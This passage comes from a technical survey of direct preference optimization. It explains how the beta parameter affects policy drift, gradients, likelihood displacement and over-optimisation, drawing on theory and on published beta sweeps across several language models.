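where n is the number of pairs, |Π| the number of candidate policies and V a cap on the gaps between implicit rewards. The gain over DPO lies in C^π\*, which depends only on the comparison policy and not on the worst policy imaginable. χPO should therefore do about as well as any policy that the reference model covers well.

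This result assumes that the pairs are samples from the reference model, the Bradley–Terry model holds, and the candidate policies include the ideal one. The suitable beta depends on C^π\*, which nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues offer a default beta proportional to 1/√n, but the bound then contains C^π\* instead of its square root.

The guarantee depends on the sampling condition. χPO separates policies A and B, whose differences in φ are 2.10 and 1.20, but a policy with probabilities of 0.07, 0.01 and 0.92 has almost the same χPO loss as policy A. One comparison cannot determine two probabilities, whichever function the loss applies to them. The guarantee still holds because 36% of pairs drawn from this reference model would include the third response.

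Asadi and colleagues treat the missing equation as the root of the trouble and supply one. Their method, C-3DPO (also known as C2-DPO), adds the constraint

$$\varphi(\pi(y_w \mid x)) + \varphi(\pi(y_l \mid x)) = \varphi(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)) + \varphi(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x))$$

for some increasing function φ. If φ(z) = z, the pair's total probability in the example stays at 0.8, and policy A is the only one with a margin of 1.10. If φ is the logarithm, which is convenient because DPO already computes log-probabilities, the policy becomes (0.69, 0.23, 0.08), with a KL divergence of 0.18. They prove that under any such constraint an optimal policy makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. In training they use a penalty for violations in place of a strict constraint, and they report better scores than DPO on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, for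 models of up to 13 billion parameters.

The constraint limits drift less than the example suggests. Two long responses may together account for only 10⁻⁴⁸ of the probability for a prompt, so fixing their total leaves the policy free to redistribute practically all the rest.

### When both responses become less likely

The margin is the difference between two log-ratios, so it can grow while both are falling. In the earlier worked pair, the reference model's log-probabilities were −115 for the preferred response and −125 for the rejected one. A policy that gives −120 and −140 has log-ratios of −5 and −15 and a margin of 10. Its loss at beta 0.1 is 0.313, the same as before, but the preferred response is now 148 times less likely than under the reference model instead of 148 times more likely.

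This happens in real training runs, and Asadi and colleagues cite eight earlier papers that report it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls it *likelihood displacement* and describes cases where it did serious harm. In one, training a language model to refuse unsafe prompts moved probability from the preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning, which made the model less safe. The paper traces the problem to pairs whose two responses are too similar. It measures similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which compares the model's internal representations of the two responses. Removing the pairs with the highest length-normalised scores prevented the harm.

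A developer may also want both responses to lose probability. Song and colleagues argue this using an example with three responses, which the policy can only treat as evenly spaced points on a line. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. If the data contain only the first two and favour the second, the policy can raise the second relative to the first only by moving probability towards the third. At a margin of log 3, the probabilities are 0.08, 0.23 and 0.69. The preferred response has become less likely, while the third has more than doubled in probability without appearing in the data. The loss is the same whether the third response is the best of the three, in which case DPO has generalised correctly, or harmful, in which case the policy has become worse.

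Underspecification and similarity are therefore complementary explanations. The loss allows both probabilities to fall, and how the network's parameters link responses determines where the probability goes. C-3DPO's constraint would block both the harmful and the helpful case, because in this example the second response's probability can never rise above one third.

Early theoretical work on displacement analyzed only single gradient steps, so it did not establish whether further training would correct the problem. Gopalan and colleagues find that displacement can persist even when the loss is at its minimum and data is unlimited.

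What a low DPO loss does guarantee is the subject of *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* by Wills, Li and colleagues (2026). Their measure, *contextual preference accuracy*, is ranking accuracy by implicit reward, with half credit for ties. A standard result about logistic losses then gives

$$\text{best accuracy} - \text{accuracy} \le \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}$$

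where the excess loss is the amount by which the expected loss, over the whole population of comparisons, exceeds the lowest value that any predictor could achieve. An excess of 0.02 guarantees accuracy within 20 percentage points of the best possible, and an excess of 0.0002 guarantees it within 2 points. The best possible accuracy is itself below 100% when people disagree. If three quarters of annotators agree on every pair, it is 75%.

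Wills and colleagues state that high contextual preference accuracy does not mean that the policy itself ranks the preferred response higher, that this response has become more probable, or that the policy's outputs have improved. Nor does it measure drift, since policies A and B have the same accuracy on the only pair in their dataset.

### When the policy cannot represent the reward

Missing data and scarce labels are obstacles for DPO, and so is its derivation's assumption of an unrestricted policy, which a neural network doesn't satisfy. Gopalan and colleagues show that when no available policy has implicit rewards that match the true ones, DPO finds the closest available match to the true preference probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it is compared in the data. These weights can determine which policy DPO learns, though they make no difference if an exact match exists.

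Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, a reference model that gives each of them one third, and a policy with a single parameter θ:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1)}{e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta} + 1}$$

Raising θ favours the first response over the third, but it also lowers the second, which is the best. The correct ordering of second, first, third is out of reach. With unlimited and perfectly accurate Bradley–Terry data at beta 1, the result depends on which comparisons dominate:

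| Most frequent comparison | First response | Second response | Third response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Reference model) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| First against third | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| All equally frequent | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| First against second | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| Second against third | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 2.75 |

When most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO makes the best response less likely and ends up with a lower expected reward than the reference model. RLHF with an accurate reward model would not do worse than the reference model, because it maximises expected reward directly and can always leave the reference model unchanged. The reference model gives all three responses equal probability, so poor coverage does not explain DPO's failure here.

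A large beta limits how much reward the policy loses by moving in the wrong direction, but it can't correct the direction. With the lopsided data, θ settles at 1/β, so at beta 10 the policy moves only a little and the expected reward is 1.97. No beta brings the expected reward above 2.

The reference model matters because training starts from it. When beta is large and the policy stays close to the reference model, the implicit rewards the policy can reach depend almost entirely on how the reference model's log-probabilities change with small changes in the parameters. These log-probabilities would change differently in another reference model from the same family, so the same dataset could push the policy in a different direction.

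*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2024. For log-linear policies, the type used in this example, it bounds DPO's shortfall in expected reward by terms that grow with beta plus a term proportional to d/(βn), where d is the number of policy parameters. When the reward is not representable, the bound also includes beta times the KL divergence between the best log-linear policy and the ideal policy. The paper infers that tuning beta can control this extra error, whereas RLHF's extra error is constant. That doesn't apply to the lopsided example, because the extra term describes the best log-linear policy, which DPO doesn't find when one comparison dominates the data.

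Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the implicit rewards. These variables are restricted to directions that would not change the RLHF solution near the reference model. In the example, an auxiliary variable can add the same amount to the first and second rewards. The combined rewards can then match the true ones exactly at θ = −1/(2β), and the policy moves towards the best response however lopsided the data. They report that AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO in tests on language models. However, a one-parameter policy exaggerates the problem, and those tests are only indirect evidence of how much the problem affects networks with billions of parameters.

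A larger network can reduce this kind of error, but not error that comes from the preferences themselves. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C. The Bradley–Terry model then requires 90% to prefer A to C. If the real figure is 75%, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons, even though the ordering of A, B and C is consistent. Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch by adding the log-odds around each triangle of responses. The sums are all zero only when a Bradley–Terry reward exists, and here the sum is log 3. Under some assumptions about how extreme the preferences can be, they prove that the mismatch sets a lower bound on DPO's excess loss, whatever the model's size.

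## Gradient analysis: training as beta approaches zero or grows large

The theory so far describes where training would end if it ran to completion. Real runs stop after a limited number of steps, so how far they get depends on the gradient of the loss along the way. Beta affects that gradient in two opposing ways.

### Step size and cutoff

For one pair, the DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−βΔ)), and its derivative with respect to the margin is

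$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Training changes the policy's parameters θ, not the margin itself. The chain rule gives the form that Rafailov and colleagues published:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta\Delta)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the direction that raises the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The factor β scales every update. The weight σ(−βΔ) lies between 0 and 1, starts at one half, and shrinks as the margin Δ grows. The reference model is frozen, so it has no gradient and affects the update only through this weight.

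Beta therefore acts both as a step size and as a cutoff. The weight falls to a tenth of its starting value at a margin of about 2.9/β, after which the pair contributes little. These are the values for the earlier worked pair, whose margin is 10:

| Beta | Size of slope at the start (Δ = 0) | Weight at Δ = 10 | Size of slope at Δ = 10 | Margin at which the weight has fallen to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
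| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.475 | 0.0048 | 294 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.269 | 0.027 | 29 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 2.9 |

When training starts, the loss is 100 times as steep at beta 1 as at beta 0.01, but by the time the margin Δ reaches 10, it is only about one hundredth as steep. For any given positive margin, the loss is steepest at a beta of about 1.28/Δ, where the size of its slope is 0.278/Δ. At a margin of 10, that beta is 0.128.

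The slope of the loss is negative at every margin, so training on a pair with a single recorded label always pushes its margin up. Yang and colleagues make this point when they contrast DPO with RLHF. Training can push the margin down only when the data also contain the opposite judgment. If a share p of the judgments favour one response, the average slope is −β(p − σ(βΔ)), which changes sign at the ideal margin. With one judgment per pair, a large beta restrains the policy only by weakening the upward push.

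### Beta close to zero

When beta is small, the loss is approximately log 2 − βΔ/2, so it barely changes with the margin Δ. At beta 0.0001, a margin of 100 nats lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.688. Pairs also get nearly equal weights, 0.5025 for a margin of −100 and 0.4975 for a margin of +100.

Since the reference model enters the gradient only through these weights, it drops out in the limit. This explains the comment in an earlier version of Hugging Face's trainer that the reference model is ignored as beta approaches zero. Cerebras' *modelzoo.common.pytorch.model_utils.DPOLoss* has the same comment and lists a typical range for beta of 0.1 to 0.5. In that range the weights are far from equal, as the table shows for beta 0.1. Even in the limit, the reference model matters because training starts from it.

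As beta approaches zero, the weight on each preference pair in DPO's gradient approaches a constant. Training therefore keeps pushing to widen the gap between the policy's log-probabilities for the two responses, however large the gap already is. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version of DPO without the weight, which has the same gradient direction as this limit, and found that it could make the language model degenerate.

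Under plain gradient descent, a small beta also shrinks the gradient. The first step at beta 0.001 is a hundredth the size of the first step at beta 0.1. A short run can therefore leave the policy almost unchanged at the beta values where theory predicts the most drift.

### Large beta

Dividing the loss by beta doesn't change which policy minimises it, and makes the other limit easier to see:

$$\lim_{\beta \to \infty} \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}\right) = \max(0, -\Delta)$$

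As beta grows large, the weight approaches 1 for pairs with a negative margin and 0 for pairs with a positive margin. A positive margin requires only that the policy favour the preferred response more than the reference model does. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the preferred response is 20 nats lower than for the rejected one. If training narrows the policy's gap to 19 nats, the margin is 1. At beta 10 the weight is 0.00005, although the policy is still about 180 million times more likely to write the rejected response.

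Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, studied a similar limit for SimPO, a relative of DPO with no reference model. SimPO's loss compares a target γ with the margin M, the difference between the policy's length-normalised log-probabilities for the two responses. The weight on a pair is σ(β(γ − M)), which tends to 1 when M is below the target and 0 when it is above, as beta grows. RePO uses these limiting weights directly, so it has no beta. The paper's lemma states that SimPO's gradient converges to RePO's, but this holds only after dividing by beta, since SimPO's gradient also has a factor of beta that grows without limit. Wu and colleagues note that Adam, the optimizer they have in mind, cancels that factor.

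SimPO was tested at betas of 1, 3, 5 and 10 with γ fixed. Its results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with a rival system's, improved with beta and then levelled off. In one RePO run, the share of pairs with no gradient rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400 of 467. Ignoring about half the data at any moment evidently did little harm, since RePO won slightly more comparisons than SimPO did at beta 10, with 51.1% against 49.6% for Llama3-8B and 66.6% against 65.0% for Gemma2-9B.

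Wu and colleagues also applied the hard cutoff to DPO's own margin. The length-corrected win rate rose from 48.2% to 50.3% with Llama3-8B and from 70.4% to 73.8% with Gemma2-9B. These gains are weaker evidence for a very large beta in DPO than they may appear, because RePO's target is tunable and its results got worse when the target was too low or too high. DPO's limit fixes the target at zero, which only requires improving on the reference model's gap.

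### A sweep under plain gradient descent

The most detailed measurements of beta's effect on the gradient come from an August 2026 preprint by Kruzhilov. The experiments cover four models with 2.7 to 4 billion parameters and three preference datasets. All of them use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, totaling 33 million parameters in the main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It is unknown whether the results hold for larger models or full fine-tuning, and no independent group appears to have repeated the experiments.

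The main sweep trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, which has 36,299 training pairs and 1,920 validation pairs. It used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which only multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, so the effect of beta on step size is fully visible. Few developers fine-tune language models with SGD. Training ran for six passes over the data, or 9,078 steps, with a batch size of 24 and a peak learning rate of 0.0002.

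The formula predicts that the first gradient is exactly proportional to beta, because every margin starts at zero. Kruzhilov checked this at betas of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01, averaging over five seeds. The ratio of gradient size to beta was constant to within about 2% across this 20-fold range.

The same four settings gave a final KL divergence of 0.04, 0.35, 0.83 and 0.54 nats per token. Drift was thus higher at beta 0.002 than at 0.01, as the usual advice predicts, but it fell steeply at the two smaller values. A denser sweep located the peak:

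| Beta | KL divergence (nats per token) | Mean validation margin (nats) | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 13.5 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 10.4 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 9.9 |
| 0.003 | 0.99 | 152 | 9.9 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 | 10.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 11.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 | 12.6 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 13.8 |

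Each row shows results from the epoch with the lowest validation error. Most rows are averages over two to five seeds, but the last row uses only one. The KL estimates come from eight sampled responses to each of 256 validation prompts.

The error in the last column is the average of −log σ(g), where g is the policy's own log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses. It measures how well the policy's probabilities fit the preferences, and its values can be compared across rows because it doesn't include the training beta. The row with the most drift also had the best fit. From beta 0.003 upwards, each increase in beta reduced drift and worsened fit, so the conventional trade-off held over the whole range practitioners normally use and reversed only at much smaller values.

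### Why drift peaks at an intermediate beta

Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple stopping rule. Suppose updates on a pair become negligible once the slope falls below some tolerance τ, which stands for gradient noise, the decaying learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

$$\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

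The slope at the start of training is β/2. If β is below 2τ, the slope starts below the tolerance τ, and the analysis predicts no movement. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. The predicted margin is largest, at 0.278/τ, when β is about 4.6τ. At higher values of β, the slope falls to the tolerance at a smaller margin.

With τ = 0.0006, which is close to Kruzhilov's estimates, the peak should be at a beta of about 0.0028 with a margin of 464. The predictions at other values, in nats, are:

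| Beta | β/τ − 1 | Predicted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.67 | 0 (below 2τ) |
| 0.002 | 2.33 | 424 |
| 0.01 | 15.7 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 166 | 51 |

The measured averages were much lower, at 122 for beta 0.002 and 75 for beta 0.01. Kruzhilov treats the formula as an upper bound for a single pair and multiplies the curve by about 0.35 to match the average. The peak's location gives τ = 0.00060, and the curve's shape gives 0.00064. Both estimates come from the same sweep, so their agreement shows only that the formula can describe these runs.

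The dead zone is less dead than its name suggests. Beta 0.001 is below 2τ, yet the policy drifted by 0.35 nats per token, which is more than at beta 0.02. Slow training explains this better than a threshold. Under SGD, one step on a pair raises its margin by approximately

$$\eta\, g^2\, \beta\, \sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

where η is the learning rate and g is now the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the parameters. While the weight is still near one half, the margin after a whole run is about βS/2, where S is g² times the sum of all the learning rates. Kruzhilov estimates g at about 250 and the sum at 0.908, so S is about 57,000. This predicts margins of 14 at beta 0.0005 and 28 at beta 0.001, and the measured values were 16 and 28.

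This close agreement is partly luck, because g is a rough average over a batch and grows during training. The same calculation, with the cutoff included, is off by about a factor of two at beta 0.002 and 0.01. But it needs no threshold and suggests that the policies at the smallest betas were still moving slowly when training ended.

A different experiment supports the same conclusion. With Qwen2.5-3B on the dialogue dataset HH-RLHF, at five times the learning rate, the run at beta 0.001 reached a much lower validation error than the run at 0.01. Gradients in the small-beta runs surged late in training as g increased, which partly made up for the slow start. The peak's location therefore depends on the learning rate, the data and the length of the run, so 0.0028 can't be assumed to hold for other set-ups.

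### Why losses at different betas are not comparable

The standard loss depends only on the product of beta and the margin, so very different margins can give the same loss, as in the worked pair. Kruzhilov shows that the loss can therefore hide large differences between real runs.

The clearest example uses Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with SGD and four seeds. One configuration had a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001. The other had twice the beta and half the learning rate. The product of beta and learning rate was the same, so margins grew at about the same speed at first. The loss initially fell faster at beta 0.02, because the same margin counts for twice as much. That run then reached its cutoff sooner and slowed down, and the other caught up. After six epochs:

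| | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation DPO loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL divergence (nats per token) | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| Instructions followed on IFEval, strict, per prompt | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The policy that drifted about three times as far had an AlpacaEval win rate 14 points lower, although the loss did not distinguish the two policies. Qwen2.5-14B judged the answers in place of the benchmark's usual judge, so these win rates are not comparable with published ones. The gap was under two points on IFEval, which needs no judge because software can check whether answers follow its instructions.

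In a single-seed comparison on HelpSteer3, betas of 0.05 and 0.1 gave nearly the same loss (0.583 and 0.585), but KL divergence differed 10-fold. In runs with Ministral-3B at betas of 0.01 and 0.03, KL divergence differed roughly six-fold. Losses don't always match this closely, however. On HH-RLHF, validation losses differed by up to 0.03 even though the product of beta and learning rate was the same.

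Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by beta and subtract a constant so that it starts at zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rescaled}} = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}$$

The rescaled loss has slope −σ(−βΔ), so beta sets only the cutoff and the learning rate alone sets the step size. Rescaling does not change the best policy. As beta approaches zero, the rescaled loss becomes −Δ/2 instead of a constant, so training at beta 0 is possible. Under the stopping rule with the same τ, the final margin is log((1 − τ)/τ)/β, which rises steadily as beta falls, with no dead zone or peak.

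For SGD, the change only affects the choice of learning rate, because multiplying the rate by beta gives the same updates. On HelpSteer3 with eight pairs of seeds, the length-corrected win rate was 54.7% for the standard loss and 55.5% for the rescaled loss, a difference well within the noise. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that the rescaled loss trains better models.

In the rescaled version, the two UltraFeedback configurations have the same learning rate but clearly different training losses, so this version does distinguish them. Because step size is held equal, these runs also isolate beta's role as a cutoff. The smaller beta produced more drift, consistent with the usual advice.

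Rescaled losses agree across betas only while βΔ is small, so Kruzhilov goes too far in describing them as comparable. For the worked pair with a margin of 10, the same policy has a rescaled loss of −4.9 at beta 0.01, −3.8 at 0.1 and −0.69 at 1. The unscaled margin, the KL divergence and the quality of the outputs are safer for comparing runs at different betas.

### What Adam hides

Most developers fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the running root-mean-square size of that gradient. If beta multiplies every gradient, it multiplies both averages, and most of its effect cancels. Kruzhilov writes the update as

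$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = -\eta\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon/\beta}$$

where m̂ and v̂ are the averages of the gradient and its square after taking out the factor of beta, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, usually 10⁻⁸. Beta affects the step size only when ε/β is comparable to √v̂ or larger.

Kruzhilov estimates from logged gradients that Adam's first steps shrink by half at a beta of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2 on HH-RLHF. Both thresholds fall by at least a factor of ten as gradients grow during training. A larger ε or gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient, can raise the thresholds. Betas between 0.01 and 0.2 are at least 900 times the higher threshold.

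AdamW runs on UltraFeedback with five seeds fit this account. At betas of 10⁻⁸, 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, the loss stayed near log 2 and the KL divergence near zero, while at 0.001 the policy clearly learned. Under SGD on HelpSteer3, a beta of 0.001 was already small enough to slow learning below its peak rate.

With Adam at ordinary betas, the cutoff is therefore the main effect that remains. All runs start with steps of about the same size, but with a smaller beta, pairs keep contributing to the gradient until they reach larger margins. This reconciles the peak under SGD with the usual finding that a smaller beta causes more drift. Four-seed runs on HelpSteer3 with Adam and the rescaled loss support this explanation. The policies at betas of 0 and 0.002 moved most aggressively, and the policy at 0.015 had the highest validation error. Training at beta 0 was also the least stable, as might be expected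 from a loss that never levels off.

Adam's effect goes beyond this cancellation. If most pairs reach their cutoff together, the gradients shrink, and Adam gradually scales the remaining gradients back up. A large beta may then restrain drift less than the single-pair formula implies.

### Whether a higher beta is more aggressive

OpenAI and Thinking Machines call high values of beta conservative, while He and colleagues' paper on SP²DPO associates them with stronger updates. Both descriptions can be true of the same loss at different times. Adding up the SGD steps for a single pair, with g held constant, gives an equation for the margin that appears in Kruzhilov's appendix:

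$$\Delta + \frac{e^{\beta\Delta} - 1}{\beta} = \beta S$$

S is again g² times the sum of the learning rates, and it measures how much training the pair has had. The resulting margins, in nats, are:

| Amount of training (S) | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 46 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 457 | 92 | 14 |

The margin is largest at beta 1 in a very short run, at beta 0.01 in a very long one, and at an intermediate beta for run lengths in between. This calculation has no stopping tolerance.

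Adam mostly removes the early advantage of a high beta, so "conservative" is the better description of ordinary DPO training. But Adam cancels only a factor that all the gradients share. SP²DPO gives each pair its own beta, so pairs with a higher beta get a stronger push than others in the same batch until their margins approach the cutoff. He and colleagues' description is accurate for that early phase, even with Adam.

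## Controlled experiments that vary beta

A beta sweep trains the same starting model several times, changing only beta, and compares the resulting policies. Kruzhilov's sweeps mainly measured gradients, margins and drift. In most sweeps that measured response quality, lowering beta improved it up to a point and then made it worse. That point depends on the model and on how long training lasts.

### Reward against drift

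In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested several values of beta on a task where they could measure the true reward: continuing a film review in a positive tone. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a small model for the time, on IMDb reviews and sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings. They scored the continuations with a sentiment classifier, which gave six preference pairs per opening. They then trained policies with DPO at betas of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Every 100 steps, they recorded the KL divergence and the average reward from the same classifier on test prompts.

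Each checkpoint is a point on a graph, with KL divergence on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. The *reward–KL frontier* is the upper edge of these points, the most reward a method achieves at each level of drift. A method with a higher frontier gets more reward for the same drift. Moving right along one frontier increases reward but also increases drift.

For ideal policies, the slope of this frontier is beta, measured in units of expected reward gained per additional nat of divergence. In the earlier three-response example, lowering beta from 1 to 0.5 raised the expected reward from 1.35 to 1.76 and the KL divergence from 0.32 to 0.92 nats. The average gain was 0.68 units of reward per nat, which lies between the two betas. As beta falls, each additional nat adds less reward, but the expected reward never decreases.

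DPO's frontier lay above that of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. The experiment is good evidence that DPO optimises well on this task, but weaker evidence about beta, because the frontier combines checkpoints from all four betas and longer training can move a policy along it just as a lower beta can. The slope rule also doesn't apply exactly, because the continuation with the higher classifier score was always labelled as preferred, and such one-sided labels have no finite ideal margin at any beta.

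Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned beta on the harder tasks. They used 0.5 for summarisation and their default of 0.1 for dialogue, and they acknowledged that the summarisation results might understate what DPO could do. The win rates they reported on summarisation, 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO, are therefore little help in choosing a beta.

### Over-optimisation

In real tasks nobody has the true reward, and a policy can score higher on an imperfect substitute while its responses get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this *over-optimisation* in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one fixed reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimised against the second. Raising the second model's score too far could lower the first model's score.

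DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether it would behave in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues left this open in 2023, noting that a slight late decline in their dialogue results might be an example. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models of three sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) on the TL;DR summarisation data, using seven betas and three losses, for a total of 63 combinations. The losses were DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss gives no gradient on a pair once βΔ reaches 1. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

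For all three losses, the summaries' win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The 1B model drifted furthest at a given beta, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9B model's win rate held up better, with little or no decline under IPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues report similar trends for Gemma2-2B and for the HH-RLHF dialogue data.

The decline also came early. In the 6.9B runs with weak constraints, summaries were usually best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept rising. Training had not yet repeated any data, so overfitting from multiple passes can't be the cause. A low beta can therefore look good or bad depending on when training stops.

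To describe the hump, they borrowed a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

R is the quality of the responses, and a and b are fitted constants. (The original papers write b as β, but it is unrelated to DPO's beta.) The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times as large, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in quality but don't establish this particular curve, so the factor of 7.4 shouldn't be taken as a prediction.

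IPO reached lower KL divergences than DPO at the same beta, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had argued it should. These experiments used the IPO loss (βΔ − 1)², which has a target margin of 1/β. That is twice the 1/(2β) target in the version given earlier, so the comparison wasn't biased toward IPO. SLiC over-optimised about as much as DPO, even though its loss also stops increasing the margin at 1/β. This may be because SLiC doesn't reduce margins that pass 1/β, whereas IPO does.

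Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor ranking accuracy by implicit reward predicted the win rate. This is unsurprising for the loss, since the runs used different betas and their losses were not on a common scale. Ranking accuracy doesn't have that problem, so its result is more informative. It shows that a policy can fit held-out preferences better without writing better summaries.

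As the probabilities of preferred responses dropped on held-out data, win rates first rose and then fell, much as they did when plotted against KL divergence. A drop in these probabilities was therefore no clearer a warning of declining win rates than a rise in KL divergence.

In the same paper, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose sequences of actions in a tree, with three choices at each step and a single preference pair as data. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, both sequences in the pair became less likely, and substantial probability moved to sequences absent from the data. Gopalan and colleagues had doubted that training would produce the extreme case that Song and colleagues constructed. In this toy experiment, ordinary training moved the policy in that direction but didn't reach that extreme.

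### The best beta for 7B chat models

If quality rises and then falls, each training setup should have a best beta. In July 2024, Liu, Liu and Cohan looked for it in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from two public SFT models, one based on Mistral 7B and the other, Tülu 2, on Llama 2 7B, and used the original version of each as its reference. They trained on about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored four responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response was the preferred one, and the rejected one was chosen at random from the other three.

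Training lasted three passes over the data. Liu, Liu and Cohan saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They scored it on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as both judge and rival and a correction for length:

| Beta | Mistral 7B win rate | Tülu 2 7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57% | 8.50% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 9.38% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 9.96% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | **10.46%** |
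| 0.01 | **16.25%** | 7.86% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | degenerate output |

They concluded that the best beta is well below the usual 0.1, and that setting it slightly too low quickly hurts performance. The second conclusion has better support. With 804 test prompts, each score has a standard error of roughly one percentage point from chance alone, so the Tülu 2 scores from 0.1 to 0.02 are hard to tell apart, as are the two best Mistral scores. Mistral's gain of 2.2 points between 0.1 and 0.01 is suggestive, but the dip at 0.05 shows how noisy the series is. The sharp drops at the bottom of the table are harder to attribute to chance, especially Tülu 2's collapse.

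A smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, also scored best at a beta of 0.02, reaching 5.89%, up from 4.82% before DPO. Its scores at the other betas from 0.1 to 0.005 varied irregularly between 4.75% and 5.52%, and its output degenerated only at 0.001. The beta at which output starts to degenerate therefore depends on the model. Later work doesn't consistently find 0.01 best either. In Kruzhilov's 2026 runs on UltraFeedback, a policy trained at 0.02 beat one trained at 0.01 by 14 points, although the model, judge and learning rates were different.

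A likely reason for the collapse is that the gradient weight is nearly constant at very low betas. At a beta of 0.005, a pair with a margin of 50 nats still has a weight of 0.44. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues had already trained a model without that weight, and its summaries consisted mostly of the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

The sweep also measured ranking accuracy on held-out pairs in both senses, by implicit reward and by the policy's own probabilities:

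| Beta | Mistral, implicit reward | Mistral, policy probability | Tülu 2, implicit reward | Tülu 2, policy probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% | 50.0% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Lowering beta changed accuracy by implicit reward only slightly, and in opposite directions for the two models. This is close to the theoretical prediction that ideal policies at different betas fit the preferences equally well. Accuracy by policy probability rose by more than 20 points for both models, because larger margins overturn more of the reference model's rankings. (The paper's text describes a positive correlation between beta and this accuracy, but its figures show the reverse.)

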